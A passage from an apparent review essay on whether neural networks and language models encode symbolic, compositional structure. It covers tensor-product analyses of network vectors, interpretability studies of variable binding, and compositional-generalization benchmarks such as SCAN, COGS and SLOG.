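| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| No positions | present | present | present | present |

For all ten of the list-reversing networks described earlier, the scheme that counts positions from both directions gave at least 99.98% accuracy. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, and counting only from the left did poorly. This makes sense because the networks have to output the last letter first.

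The researchers repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. The scheme that used positions from both directions averaged over 99% accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases and 97.3% in the other. The scheme based on neighbours did worse in every case despite having 729 roles to adjust rather than 21, so a good fit depends on more than how many numbers can be tuned. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, even the scheme without positions worked reasonably well, so the networks seem to have relied on order mainly when their task required it.

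### Full stops in seven language models

A language model computes one vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at each layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop would hold the sentence before it. They tested this in seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2, by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that vector.

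The decoder was always right on short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even when it received a TPR with the roles subject, verb and object instead of the real vector. For lists of three to five nouns, a TPR whose roles were positions counted from both ends of the list did about as well as the real vectors. The same scheme worked well for longer sentences with varied grammar, and it clearly beat a scheme based on each word's grammatical function. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly the order of the words and much less of the syntax.

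This part of the study has the same weakness as a probe. The researchers trained the decoder themselves, so its success doesn't show that the language model uses the structure.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The next experiment avoided this problem by putting the TPR vectors back into the language model. McCoy and colleagues chose GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and gave it six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
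- choosing which conclusion follows from two premises
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning statements into questions

They replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the problem at all 25 layers and left its vectors for the instructions unchanged. The model then had to produce its answer from the replacements.

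In the scheme that worked best, each token's vector held that token and all the earlier ones, and each role specified two places in the structure, such as "the subject noun, as recorded at the object's adjective". With these roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the model's vectors apparently combine information from several tokens.

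The measure counts correct answers rather than answers that match the original model's. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the logic problems right, so a replacement could reach the same score without being a faithful copy, by failing on different problems.

### Editing one part of a vector

If a vector really is a sum of role-filler products, it should be possible to change one of them and leave the rest alone. To change the last letter of Q M Z to U, the researchers took the network's own vector and computed

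code(Q M Z) − (Z in third place) + (U in third place)

using the TPR's estimates for the last two terms. The swap of "twice" for "thrice" described earlier works the same way. The small letter networks responded correctly almost every time.

For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with an average accuracy of 0.903. Some changed a filler. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Others changed a role and kept the filler, which is the harder test of structure:

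| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Moving a relative clause can also require changing its verb from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS made that change. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure rarely worked. So GPT-OSS's vectors in these tasks reflect grammar, unlike the vectors for full stops.

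Editing only a word's own vectors, while leaving its traces in later words unchanged, was nearly enough to change a filler. Accuracy dropped substantially when the same method was used to change a role, so information about structure seems to be spread over many tokens.

These edits are the study's strongest evidence against eliminativism, because the symbolic description predicted their effects on the network. An eliminativist could still reply that a short program could solve all six tasks perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks involving everyday language are only partly systematic, and they leave those to future work.

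### Pairs that the analysis had never seen

A TPR might also fit well if the network has an unrelated vector for each pairing of filler and role, like the John-subject and John-object units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. The fitted TPR can reproduce these vectors by memorizing every pair.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the data used to fit the TPR and then tested it on them. Suppose a network copies lists and the TPR has never seen A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. Given A M C D Q W, it can place M, Q and W. If the network's code for each pair were unrelated to the others, the TPR could only guess how the remaining three letters go into the three empty places, and one guess in 3! = 6 would be right. In general the baseline for n unseen pairs is

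1 / n!

With one unseen pair this is 100%, since one letter and one place are left, so only cases with two or more are informative.

Almost all the networks clearly beat the baseline as the number of unseen pairs grew, though some results varied a lot between runs. The exceptions were the ordinary transformer that alternated letters from both ends of a list, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues note that noise can hide systematic binding, but there is no evidence of it for arithmetic, even though the replacement vectors and the edits both worked. The problems used only 19 numbers in a few positions, so the TPR could have memorized a vector for each pairing of number and position.

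This test examines the networks' codes. Some pairs were held out from the analysis, but the networks had trained on all of them, so the test doesn't show that a network would handle a pair missing from its own training.

### What DISCOVER leaves open

The experimenter has to supply the roles. In the language tasks, a program written by the researchers decides which noun is the subject and which is the object. McCoy and colleagues chose to do this to separate how a network represents information from which information it represents. But a good fit doesn't show that the network uses exactly these roles. A TPR with positions counted from both directions can also fit a network that encodes positions only from the left, because the TPR doesn't have to use the positions counted from the right.

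In 2020, Soulos and others applied an earlier version of the method, which could find roles automatically, to recurrent networks trained on SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice". Their edits also changed those networks' behaviour.

A good fit is also weak evidence about which vector code a network uses. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major vector symbolic architectures, including holographic reduced representations, are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR. Even adding the filler and role vectors can be a special case. If each vector has an extra entry of 1, their tensor product contains a copy of both, and a linear transformation can pick out the copies and add them. A vector that holds a single letter and its position could therefore pass the test without any multiplication, but a vector that holds a whole list could not, because the sum would not preserve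 which letter goes in which position.

The method describes the vectors a network produces, not how the network computes them. The researchers compare this to studying a feather's structure without asking how it grew. Most networks have no built-in tensor product, so they must produce these representations some other way.

### When the copy works better than the original

Although the decoder was trained to decode the real vectors for full stops, it was more accurate with the TPR's imitations for longer sentences. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the imitations. This result surprised the researchers and is central to their case for limitivism.

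McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain a symbolic structure with noise on top. The decoder learned to rely on the structure, and the TPR supplies it without the noise. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite even because the TPR receives the actual words and their positions, so it can restore details that the language model's vector has partly lost. What looks like noise may also be useful to the model, for example as information about the topic or what is likely to come next. The researchers suspect that such deviations may help networks with the less systematic parts of language.

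McCoy and colleagues also take the average of 0.903 for the edits as a sign that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic. An implementationalist could answer that the errors come from the analysis, since the roles the researchers guessed may be slightly wrong. Limitivism's other claim, that the deviations shrink as something increases, has even less support. They leave open whether the limit concerns more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or something else, so their results don't show that the deviations shrink as any of these increases.

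### Compositional vectors and poor generalization

Networks often fail on new combinations, for example when a word that was only a subject in training appears as an object. This is surprising if they have compositional codes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a compositional code only for the combinations it has seen.

Their illustration is word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word in a table. Its vectors approximately satisfy

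king − man + woman = queen

although later researchers have questioned how well such sums work. Nothing in a table forces related words to have related vectors. The pattern comes entirely from training, which adjusts each vector separately. If the training text had never contained "queen", that word's vector would have stayed arbitrary and the equation would fail.

The researchers offer this only as a possibility in principle. Unlike a table, a real network uses the same weights to compute vectors for new and familiar inputs. Still, the image encoders that placed unseen combinations too close to familiar ones provide some evidence of this kind of failure. The failures on spots must have another cause, because those decoders received perfect codes even for the missing positions. A network can therefore go wrong in forming the vector or in using it. To find out which happens in language, someone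 could keep a word out of one role throughout a network's own training, then compare the network's vector for the new pairing with the one a TPR predicts.

### How a transformer keeps track of variables

Other groups have studied the processing that DISCOVER leaves out. In a transformer, each token has a vector that every layer adds to, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

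Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs of 17 lines. Every line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model has to give the value of the variable named in the last line. For example, if the program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. These chains of assignments have up to four steps, and the programs also contain other chains as distractions.

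The network learned in three phases. At first it only learned to answer with a digit, which was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began mostly giving the digit from the first or second line, where long chains tended to start. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

To see how, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain and tracked where the new digit had an effect. In most programs the digit moved step by step along the chain, and one attention head helped with two different steps. The network stored digits and variable names in separate parts of the running vector. Swapping only the digit part changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part worked 87% of the time.

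This looks a lot like the addressable memory of a computer, which is what an implementationalist would expect. But when the answer was on the first line, the network usually still used its old shortcut and copied the digit straight from there. Wu and colleagues could also trace some four-step chains only partway, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete. Since the test programs came from the same source as the training programs, the results don't show whether the network could follow a chain of five steps.

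### Three ways to find out what Ann loves

In large language models, binding looks less like a computer's memory. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on questions about lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." Earlier work had suggested that a model answers a question about Ann by finding the position of her pair, the second, and then looking up what is there.

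To test this, the researchers ran a model on two lists and copied its vector for the last token from one run to the other:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Source of the copied vector: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The answer then depends on what the copied vector contains.

| Mechanism | What the vector contains | Answer from the original list |
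|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful for answering questions such as "Who loves tea?" Transformers like these can only copy information forwards, so the vector for "Tim" can't contain the word "tea" that comes after it. The model needs another way to get from "tea" back to "Tim".

All nine models mixed the three mechanisms. In lists of 20 pairs, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. Many of the other answers there came from pairs close to the correct position. A formula combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

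These models represent position imprecisely and use two other methods to compensate, whereas an address in a computer's memory works equally well wherever it points. This difference fits limitivism better than implementationalism and is stronger evidence than the imperfect edits because the errors have a pattern.

### Rules for arbitrary words

Besides binding, Marcus wanted rules that hold for every value of a variable. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama3-70B could follow such rules. Given two triples of random words with the pattern ABA or ABB, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Because the words are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Marcus and others had used the same patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

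The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each triple and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Later heads find the word that the predicted letter stands for in the unfinished triple.

To separate the marks from the words, the researchers compared pairs of triples that ended in the same word, which was an A in one triple and a B in the other. Copying the output of the relevant heads from one triple to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. Switching off the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same effect.

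Yang, Campbell and colleagues agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, but think a network can learn them without having them built in. They add that these learned symbols are not perfectly abstract, because they retain traces of particular words. This might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### Varied data matter more than the design

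Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on the same two patterns to find out when the marks appear (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026). Webb also worked on the Llama study. They took the average difference between a network's vectors for the two rules and added it at the third word of an example. If the network has a mark for the rule that doesn't depend on the words, adding this difference should switch its answer. Their "flip rate" is the share of answers that switched.

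| What varied | Least varied data | Most varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Number of words | 0% with 50 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words that only ever play one part | near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

With 100 words and two rules, the networks solved the task but had a flip rate of only 5%. A network can therefore give the right answers without such a mark, although these networks often developed one if trained for long enough.

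The setup in the last row of the table also allowed a test of new combinations, similar to Marcus's copying problem. In training, half the words appeared only as an A and half only as a B, and the test swapped these roles. Networks trained on 100 words failed, while those trained on a large vocabulary succeeded.

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention heads reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps. With 10,000 words, it also got every item right in the reversed test. Nobody yet knows how it does this. The result agrees with what Uselis and colleagues found for image classifiers.

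Like Llama, these networks had heads that mark words as A or B, but they applied the rule by a different method. A high flip rate is also modest evidence of symbols, since it shows only that one direction in the vector represents the rule regardless of the words.

### Symbols in the training data

Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, offer another way to settle the dispute. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process by which it solves it. Grammar, logic and arithmetic may be the right description of the problem even if the process in the brain is more like a neural network.

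They argue that the traditional evidence for symbols in the mind, such as people's ability to combine known words in new ways, no longer proves that mental processes operate on symbols, because neural networks can do the same. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

Griffiths and colleagues don't conclude that symbols are irrelevant. Networks show these abilities after training on language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. People also grow up with language and learn arithmetic at school, but they need far less exposure. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions.

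Li and Webb's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. All their training data came from exact rules, yet networks trained on few words or few rules first learned a different solution. Data from a symbolic system may be necessary for a network to form something like symbols, but they aren't enough unless they are also varied.

### Composition without classical symbols

Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who worked on the study of variables in programs, rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's choice. In a talk at the Australian National University, he argued that transformers have representations with real constituents and process them in ways that don't depend on their content, but don't merely implement a classical system. In his view, attention heads let a transformer combine vectors by "fuzzy variable binding". He concludes that networks can learn to be systematic from data and are a plausible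 model of how people process language.

The mixture of mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found is a good example of fuzzy binding. Millière's own study is a less clear example, because its network eventually followed chains of variables almost without error. He also seems to overemphasize attention, since a plain network without attention has now passed the same tests as a transformer, at least on small problems.

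A defender of the classical view could say that a fuzzy implementation is still an implementation, just as a computer with an unreliable memory is still a computer. To answer this, Millière would need cases where the fuzziness explains something that an exact symbol system with added noise does not. The lists of 20 pairs might be such a case, because the models' errors clustered near the right position. But human memory for lists is also worst in the middle, and defenders of the classical view have long attributed such errors to memory limits.

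## What benchmarks of systematic generalization show

McCoy and colleagues looked inside networks that already did well at their tasks. Benchmarks instead measure how many combinations a network gets right when those combinations were deliberately left out of its training data.

### How the tests are built

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. A small grammar combines 13 words into 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the answer is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, including at random. The length split trains the network on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests it on those that need 24 to 48. The "jump" split trains the network on "jump"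 only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction, and tests it on commands such as "jump twice".

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to English. Their networks read a sentence and write its meaning in a logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The asterisk stands for "the", and the numbers are word positions counted from 0, so x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ the eating and x₄ the cake. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". COGS has 21 such gaps between training and test, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word fills a new place in a familiar structure. The other three are structural. Two require deeper nesting than occurs in training, and one uses phrases such as "the cake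 on the table" as subjects, though they occur only as objects in training.

In CFQ, a network turns questions into database queries. For "Who directed Elysium?", the query retrieves every x that is a person and directed a film with a certain identification number. CFQ's designers split the questions so that the patterns of combination in training and test differ as much as possible, a method that *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) also uses with SCAN. PCFG SET, from *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), consists of operations on strings. For example, reversing A B C and then repeating the result gives C B A C B A. One of its tests uses pairs of operations that were never adjacent in training, and another uses nine or more operations after training on at most eight. SLOG extends COGS with 17 structural gaps, including some that involve questions and relative clauses, as in "The cake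 that Liam found was eaten".

### The first results

Lake and Baroni's best network got 99.8% of SCAN's random split right, and a similar network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. On the length split, the best network averaged 20.8%. Its accuracy rose to 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct output length, so some of the errors came from stopping at the wrong point. The networks also did very poorly on the "jump" split. According to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), the networks had memorized real biases in the training set. In training, "jump" never occurs with "twice", much as the last digit was never 1 in Marcus's copying problem.

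On the COGS benchmark, LSTMs and transformers scored 96% to 99% on an ordinary test but 16% to 35% on combinations missing from the training data. Accuracy on those combinations also varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the training data did not fully determine what a network learned about them.

Hadley's levels of systematicity help explain why the random split was so easy. A weakly systematic learner can handle familiar words in new combinations, but only in positions where it has already seen them. A strongly systematic learner can also handle them in new positions. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) suspect that the random split tests only the weak kind, while the "jump" split and all of COGS target the strong kind. In the early results, the standard networks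 of the time therefore did badly where Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected them to.

### What raised the scores

Some of the failures came from poor training settings. In *The Devil Is in the Detail* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% without adding grammar or pretraining, through changes such as longer training and a different way of encoding word positions. A network could score 18/21, or about 86%, by solving all the lexical gaps and none of the structural ones, so most of the 81% must come from lexical gaps.

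This is some of the best benchmark evidence that vectors learned without built-in symbols can support systematic generalization. Using a familiar noun in a new role is very close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and the girl. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) gives this result less weight and describes the lexical gaps as filling fixed templates. But a network with unrelated vectors for hedgehog-as-subject and hedgehog-as-object could not fill the template correctly.

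Other improvements came from adding structure to the network or to the data. The architecture in the 2019 paper on syntax and semantics keeps the two apart, and did much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that several specialized architectures score perfectly or nearly so on benchmarks like SCAN, COGS and CFQ, and that meta-learning pushed transformers past 70% on the hardest splits of SCAN and COGS. According to the same paper, nobody has shown that the specialized architectures work beyond these benchmarks. Generating extra training examples instead probably requires larger models and longer training.

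A network can also receive the rules as input. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that trained on randomly generated grammars and then received SCAN's grammar as a set of explicit schemas. It scored 99.59%, while transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on longer commands and new templates. The result supports adding symbolic structure. It shows that a network can learn to apply rules it is given, but not whether it could have found SCAN's rules from examples.

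With language models, the prompt can supply some of the structure. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model first splits a problem into simpler ones and then solves them in order, using earlier answers in later ones. With 14 worked examples, an OpenAI model reached at least 99% on every SCAN split, including length, compared with 16% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. This result does not clearly support either side, because the model had no built-in symbols, but people who knew the grammar wrote the examples that showed it where to split a command.

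### New positions and deeper structures

SCAN's length split withholds both long outputs and a combination of familiar words from training. "Jump around left thrice" has only four words but needs 24 actions, so it falls in the test set, as does every other command that joins "around" and "thrice" to a verb such as "jump" or "walk". The network that did best across Lake and Baroni's experiments solved only commands of eight or nine words, which were the most like its longest training examples.

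SLOG tests generalization to new positions separately from generalization to greater depth, and the leading systems on it combine networks with grammar. In AM-Parser, a network gives each word a type that determines what it can combine with, and hand-written rules assemble the meaning. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) replaces these types with ones that also record direction, so that a transitive verb needs its object on the right and its subject on the left. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a related system that turns each word into one of 32 discrete codes and uses a small trained network to combine them by repeatedly updating each word from its neighbours.

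The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got right. The scores for LLaMA and the plain transformer date from 2023.

| SLOG test | Plain transformer | LLaMA | Learned rules | AM-Parser | Directed types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases nested 3 deep | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| The same, 5 to 12 deep | 13 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Clauses in the middle of other clauses, 5 to 12 deep | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
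| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0 | 29 | 0 | 58 | 95 |
| Relative clause on the subject | 0 | 30 | 5 | 56 | 52 |
| All 17 tests | 27 | 40 | 67 | 71 | 91 |

Depth and position are different problems. The system with learned rules gets every deeply nested sentence right but almost none with modified subjects, while LLaMA gets some sentences with modified subjects right but none with clauses deeply nested in the middle of other clauses.

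Failures on phrases in new positions damage the case for learned vectors more than failures on deeper nesting do. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not rely on unlimited productivity, and people lose track of sentences with many nested clauses, so a network that fails at depth 12 may still be a reasonable model of a person. But nobody who understands "Noah ate the cake on the plate" has trouble with "The cake on the table burned".

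Results on deeper nesting favour symbolic rules, since the same rule applies at every level. Rules help less with phrases in new positions. AM-Parser's rules ignore direction, so its network has to give a modifier one type on an object and another on a subject. It often gets the subject type wrong, and the rules can't correct the mistake. Wei's directed types allow the same type in both places, which raised the score for prepositional phrases on subjects from 58% to 93% with the same pretrained network, and to 95% with a larger one.

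That system's 91% overall is the best published score on SLOG, but it depends partly on 26 types that Wei chose to fit COGS and SLOG, including some specifically for relative clauses and questions. The system's results on one kind of deep nesting also varied greatly from run to run.

An intermediate average on SLOG may come from a rule that always works on some grammatical patterns and always fails on others. The system with learned rules scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns. Wei sorted these 1,000 sentences by grammatical pattern and found that the system got all 414 sentences in six patterns right and all 586 in the other four wrong. It could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" but not "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the object is missing from its usual place after the verb.

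SLOG's training set must differ from that of COGS and contain some questions or relative clauses, although both papers say otherwise. They report 32,755 training examples for SLOG, while COGS has 24,155. The plain transformer, which had no pretraining, also got 97% on simple questions about the subject, which it could hardly have done without ever having seen "who". This matters because a test on a construction wholly missing from training would not test whether a model can recombine known parts.

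### Does scale alone help?

Early studies of scale were discouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data kept improving results, but compositional generalization remained hard at every amount tested. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarizes a 2022 study by Qiu and others of language models of increasing size. When the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task), larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but still worse than smaller fine-tuned ones.

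The frontier language models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on SCAN, COGS, CFQ or SLOG. The newest results are for much smaller models released in 2024. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), then trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of correcting them word by word. The table shows the accuracy after fine-tuning and the best accuracy after reinforcement learning.

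| Test | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 12% → 23% | 18% → 23% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69% → 72% | 78% → 79% |
| COGS | 81% → 84% | 82% → 83% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81% → 84% | 79% → 81% |

The 23% on the length split is barely above the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni got from a network with a single layer of 50 units. The wrong answers were often close, however. After reinforcement learning, Llama's answers matched the correct pattern of actions at 92% of positions on average. Since 23% of the answers were entirely right, the wrong ones must have matched at about 90% of positions on average. The benchmark gives no partial credit, so an answer with one wrong action out of 30 scores the same as one that is entirely wrong.

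Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the models little new. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts at each command in the length split, the fine-tuned model and the one trained with reinforcement learning each solved about 24% of the commands.

We can infer little from these models about what today's largest ones can do. A program that interprets SCAN commands takes a few dozen lines, so a current model that can write and run code would probably solve the whole benchmark. That wouldn't show whether the network itself composes systematically, because the program would do the composing.

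The strongest evidence that scale helps compositional generalization comes from artificial tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), each task is a small function, the sum of a few modules from a fixed set. A plain network receives a description of the task and an input, and must produce the function's output. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, the networks reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 on held-out tasks for all six forms of task description. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so it doesn't need to memorize each combination.

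This favours learned vectors, with two limits. More data and larger networks helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well, as Uselis and colleagues found for images. And the tasks add their modules together, so order makes no difference and the networks never had to distinguish anything like "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) suggests that the older benchmarks are also too easy in one respect. The inputs in SCAN and COGS specify what the network has to compose. In the paper's new test, TranSGrid, the network sees two 6 × 6 grids of digits and has to find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block, that turns one into the other. Any series that works counts as correct. Qi, Ye and Bian trained seven transformers on 30 million examples each.

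The largest model tested on TranSGrid, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test but only 55.3% of problems built from moves that partly cancel one another. Longer solutions don't explain the gap, since it also appeared at lengths that were common in training. When the researchers supplied all but the last move, or chose moves that hardly interacted, accuracy returned to about the level of the ordinary test. Size helped a lot, as the smallest model solved only 16% of the harder problems. It is unclear whether the gap measures systematicity. A symbolic program that knew every rule would still have to search for a solution, so TranSGrid tests planning as well as composition, and its results don't clearly favour either vector or symbolic representations.

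### What a score can't show

Pretraining undermines the design of these tests. A language model has almost certainly read sentences with hedgehogs as objects, even though COGS's training data leaves them out. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models trained specially for the test. By that standard, the 81% that Csordás and colleagues reached on COGS without pretraining is better evidence of systematicity than the 84% from Llama.

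Some low scores are misleading too. Part of the early failure on COGS came from its notation, which labels each noun by its position in the sentence, counting from zero. In training, modified nouns appear only as objects, after at least a subject, a verb and an article, so the cake in "Noah ate the cake on the plate" is x₃. In "The cake on the table burned" it is x₁, a label that no modified noun has in training. A network may interpret the sentence correctly and still fail to produce that label. *ReCOGS* (2023) changed such details without changing the meanings, and according to Vegner and colleagues, the same kinds of network then did much better on the structural gaps.

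High scores can also mislead, because a network may reach them by a shortcut. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization, since networks can do well on it with simple modelling tricks. Vegner and colleagues also cite a comparison in which benchmarks meant to measure the same ability ranked the same methods differently.

Xu, Wang and Wang asked models for the rule instead of the answers. Each model saw all 16 examples of a mapping from four-letter strings to 4 × 4 grids, in which every letter controlled four cells, and had to write a program that reproduced them. A program that used the rule needed about 40 entries, while a plain list of the examples needed 320. When each letter controlled a row, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs with about 47 entries. When the four cells were scattered at random, its programs simply listed the examples,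 with about 318 entries and almost no errors. Both kinds of program would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that checked only their outputs on these examples. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones might find the scattered rule.

Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behaviour, which benchmarks measure, from systematic representations, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about. Either could in principle occur without the other. The survey describes a transformer that failed on new combinations because it did not use the hidden variables of its task, although its vectors contained them. Redhardt and colleagues found that systematic behaviour and representations usually occurred together in their networks. When a network generalized, a linear probe could read the modules from its hidden layers, even if it could not read them from the task description. *Recombination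 without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) warns that success on a benchmark is not enough to show that a network trained with MLC has learned the rules.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built a network to show that a model can generalize to new combinations without learning compositional representations. The network receives a picture of a coloured shape and an instruction to slide the shape left or up. Two colours, two shapes and two directions give eight combinations, and training included four of them. On the new combination that differed most from training, the specially built network got every picture right, while a standard transformer, a convolutional network and two other designs got none right. The network's last layer shows where it copies each pixel from, and these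 copying patterns show that it moves whole rows and columns without treating the shape as a unit. When the task was to rotate shapes instead, it largely failed on new combinations.

The researchers conclude that a network can reach near-perfect accuracy on new combinations through a bias suited to one task, without any reusable concepts. The experiment supports the first claim well, but the second is more debatable, because moving every row by the same amount works for any shape in any colour and is therefore a reusable rule for sliding. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that enforces systematicity, and this network has one without any symbol for the shape. However, the designers supplied that mechanism, and it covers only one kind of movement.

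## Whether practice at composing makes a network systematic

Most of the networks in the last section were trained on one language and then tested on combinations missing from their training data. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network on thousands of tiny languages so that it practised working out a new language from a few examples. They call this meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and write that it successfully addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

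### One tiny language

Each language comes in a puzzle called an episode. It has a hidden grammar that translates made-up words into coloured circles. The network sees 14 worked examples and has to answer 10 new queries. These examples follow the grammar that Lake and Baroni used to test people:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
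| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

"Fep" gives the colour of the word before it three times, "blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Zup" occurs only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, so "zup fep", whose answer is yellow yellow yellow, is a new combination. A harder query is "dax blicket zup kiki lug fep". Further examples show that "kiki" applies last. The part before it gives red yellow red and the part after it gives blue blue blue, so the answer is blue blue blue red yellow red.

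In another episode "fep" might mean green, so memorizing word meanings doesn't help. The examples and the query enter a standard transformer as one string. After 100,000 training episodes the weights stay fixed, and the network has to work out each new grammar from the string alone, much as a language model follows examples in a prompt.

### The comparison with people

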